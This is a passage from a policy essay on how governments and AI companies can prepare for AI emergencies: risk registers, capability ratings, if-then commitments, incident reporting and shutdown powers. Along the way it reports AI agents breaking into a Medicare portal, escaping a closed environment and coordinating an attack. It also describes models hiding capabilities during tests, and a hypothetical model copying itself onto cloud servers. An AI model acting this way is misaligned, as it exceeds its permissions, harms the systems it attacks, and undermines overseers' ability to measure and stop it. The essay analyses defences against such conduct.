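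The government's documents only partly support this. A House of Lords committee reported in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Parliament, 2021) that officials chose which risks to include by their likelihood over the next two years. But the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the assessment completed in 2022, uses two years only for malicious acts such as terrorism, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same periods. An AI system that escaped its developer's control by accident would presumably fall under the five-year period.

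The guide's lowest band covers any risk with less than a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring in the five-year period, and the guide does not mention a floor of 1 in 100,000. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year has a 0.005 per cent chance of occurring in five years, so it would be in the same band as risks almost 40 times as likely. However, for each risk officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely extremes.

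A bigger obstacle for AI is how officials classify it. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it in a separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In response to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to the existing entry for AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the register published that July mentions that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, but none of the new entries it describes covers loss of control of AI.

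Officials could avoid this gap even without knowing what will happen. The 2026 register has an entry for "disease X", a pandemic caused by a germ that nobody has identified. It has an estimated 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening and could make up to half the population ill. Officials can still ask businesses to plan for long staff absences. They could write a similar entry for an AI system that many organisations rely on and that stops following instructions for reasons nobody understands.

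### What the three views recommend

People who think hidden risks are harder to guard against would put more effort into finding them, through broader tests, closer monitoring of AI agents and access for outside researchers. Those who see neglect of visible risks as the larger problem would make companies fix the flaws they already know about. Others would strengthen computer networks, hospitals and emergency powers, which could help whatever form the danger took.

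All three approaches appear in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone is insufficient, so they made "societal resilience" one of the agenda's four main parts. They also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them, which supports the argument from neglect.

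Some of the main ways of finding hidden dangers in AI have known gaps. A model may detect that it is being tested and conceal what it can do. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and people may struggle to check that supervision. Users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and these models are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, governments may therefore have only a few months to prepare before it becomes freely available.

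To build resilience, Bengio and colleagues prioritize fixing software flaws faster, sharing reports of serious cyber incidents, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their agenda complements the International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. The report gives similar examples of how societies can build resilience: stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

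Some measures, such as repairing software, make sense on all three views. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two British pilot schemes that used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. The schemes uncovered hidden flaws and repaired known ones, and neither criminals nor AI agents can exploit a flaw once it is repaired. The three views would still divide a limited budget differently, because engineers looking for new flaws have less time to repair known ones.

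### Rating what a government could do

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments should focus less on which AI emergency is most likely and more on what capabilities they would need across many different ones. Their proposal applies robust decision making to AI in three steps.

The researchers start with 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they use three yes-or-no questions to vary the scenarios. For loss of control, they ask whether only a few people have the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. If several scenarios fit the same answers, they choose a more severe one.

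The next step is to rate government capabilities against each scenario. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off computing power. Raters answer five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of three?
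- How much harm would it do to others, also on a scale of three?

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government would need the power to make the cloud company shut those computers down, and could use it in time only if it already had the legal authority or could get it within hours. If nothing else could stop the copies, the response would fail without that power.

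Raters judge a capability as of the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know it was needed, agree to use it and be able to reach the target. If the danger is hidden, that moment comes later, and by then the model may have spread too far for a shutdown to work. Raters don't have to predict a particular danger, but their ratings depend on how soon somebody would notice it.

Finally, a government chooses a rule for deciding which capabilities matter, and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

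| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |
| Do no harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing else can replace it |
| Worst case | It helps, nothing else can replace it, and the scenario threatens human existence |

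In a pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Coordination apparently helps with almost everything but seldom ends a crisis by itself. Two forms of it, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most rules. But mobilising institutions counted as decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing deployed systems.

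The researchers judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Existing institutions coped worst with loss of control, where the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for cyber threats.

These results can't yet support a ranking. The 52 unrated capabilities may include some that are more useful than any of the 13 rated ones. Two ratings are too few to show how much informed people would disagree, and the raters were the researchers themselves, who often had to guess about actions no government has taken. The choice of scenarios also affects the order, since each one counts equally. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat their figures as illustrations. A full study would cover 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, so a rater answering all five questions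 for each would make 9,100 judgments.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready. Making one capability certain would raise this to 31 per cent, whereas raising all 12 to 99 per cent would give 89 per cent. An incomplete response might still limit the damage, which a yes-or-no rating can't show. But if the pilot is even roughly right, a government that prepares a few capabilities very well may still be poorly protected.

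A government can take some cheap steps without waiting for a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. These steps might have helped OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal move faster through the Australian government.

### Commitments that depend on measurement

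Several AI companies have promised to adopt particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until the model has strong protection against misuse. These if-then commitments don't require anyone to predict when the ability will appear, because a test result triggers the safeguard.

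But nothing triggers the safeguard if nobody measures the ability. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous abilities that a company's commitments cover, $t$ the chance that its tests detect a covered ability, and $k$ the chance that it then keeps its promise. The share of dangerous abilities that lead to a safeguard is

$$c \times t \times k.$$

If a developer's thresholds cover 60 per cent of dangerous abilities, its tests detect 80 per cent of those covered, and it keeps its promise to act on 90 per cent of those detected, it will act on 43 per cent of dangerous abilities. Perfect tests would raise this to 54 per cent, and keeping every promise as well would raise it to 60 per cent. Only covering more abilities can raise it further, just as testing a safety valve more often can't find faults that the test is unable to detect. OpenAI had not expected its agents to coordinate before they attacked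 Hugging Face, so it would have had little reason to set a threshold for coordination.

The other two factors may also be lower than they look. A company may test for the right ability and still get the wrong answer if the model deliberately does badly. Companies also set different thresholds, and Mengesha and colleagues found no reliable way for outsiders to confirm that a model has crossed one. They add that Anthropic's latest policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. They want governments to be able to check and enforce these promises.

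A company could also adopt a trigger that isn't tied to a specific ability. For example, it might promise to suspend a test whenever its staff can't explain a model's behaviour within two days. This could catch some dangers that nobody had imagined, but it would cause false alarms, and staff under pressure might accept a poor explanation to restart the test.

### What reporting laws can speed up

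When one company reports an incident, others can search their own records for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Reporting laws are meant to make this happen sooner and more reliably. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027.

The European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents may have little practical effect before December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the duty, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article concerns high-risk systems, and an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

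A reporting deadline mostly shortens the delay between a company discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal and another 30 to tell the Australian government. If a law had required a report within 15 days of discovery, the government would have learned of the break-in after 69 days instead of 84.

Such a deadline could even discourage a company from looking, since it has nothing to report until it finds something. Owners of leaking underground tanks had a similar reason not to test them. Requiring companies to search their records every month would address this more directly. If the search could recognise the incident, a break-in would go undetected for only about 15 days on average.

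Who has to report also matters. In October 2026 the British government was still considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that the duty might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. Victims can't report break-ins they haven't noticed, such as the one at Medicare that Australia's government had missed.

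Reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws rely on an authority being able to work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. Without such an authority, a report could help people notice an incident sooner without helping them respond any faster.

### If people cannot regain control

The main objection to preparing for AI emergencies is that preparation assumes people will still be able to respond. A hospital can recover from a cyber attack, but if an AI system became too powerful to stop, recovery might be impossible. A smaller version of this problem already exists. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies, even if researchers find a dangerous ability in it the next day.

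The objection holds for recovery, but much of what Mengesha and colleagues call crisis response happens before control is permanently lost. In their pilot, the only capabilities needed for the existential scenarios but not for the less severe ones were ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. These have to work early, and a hidden loss of control might leave no time to use them.

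One response is to concentrate on prevention, including measures that don't require a description of the danger. Bengio and colleagues recommend giving AI agents only the access they need for a task, keeping records of what they do, and ensuring that people can interrupt them. An agent without access to a power station can't damage it directly, whatever the cause of its behavior. These measures deserve priority because they are in place before harm occurs. They still depend on effective barriers, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed.

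Slower deployment gives people more time to discover what they have missed. Suppose that a system would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year and has a chance $p$ of causing a permanent catastrophe with a loss of $L$ units. Suppose also that, if the danger is real, a year's delay gives developers a chance $q$ of finding and preventing it. The delay costs 1 unit and prevents an average loss of $pqL$, so it is worthwhile if

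$$p > \frac{1}{qL}.$$

If the catastrophe would eliminate 1,000 years of benefits and developers have a one-in-five chance of discovering the danger during the year, the delay is worthwhile when $p$ is above 0.5 per cent. It is never worthwhile if they would learn nothing in that time. The calculation also leaves out competitors, who might deploy a similar system during the delay.

Developers can learn more from a delay if a limited group uses the system in the meantime. This works best for harms common enough to appear in a small group. If 3,000 people use a system without serious harm, the rate of such harm could still be 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 cases among a million users. A danger that arises only when millions of copies interact, or only in a more capable system, might not appear in the trial.

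Governments can also prepare in advance to shut down dangerous AI systems. They can settle who has the authority to order a shutdown, agree with cloud companies on how to carry one out, and make sure that hospitals and power companies could run for a while without the AI systems they normally use. Without that last preparation, officials might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system because too many people depended on it. These measures can't restore control over a system that can already resist a shutdown, and a government could abuse the power to switch off its citizens' computers. But it is easier to create that power, and to put it under court supervision, before an emergency than during one.
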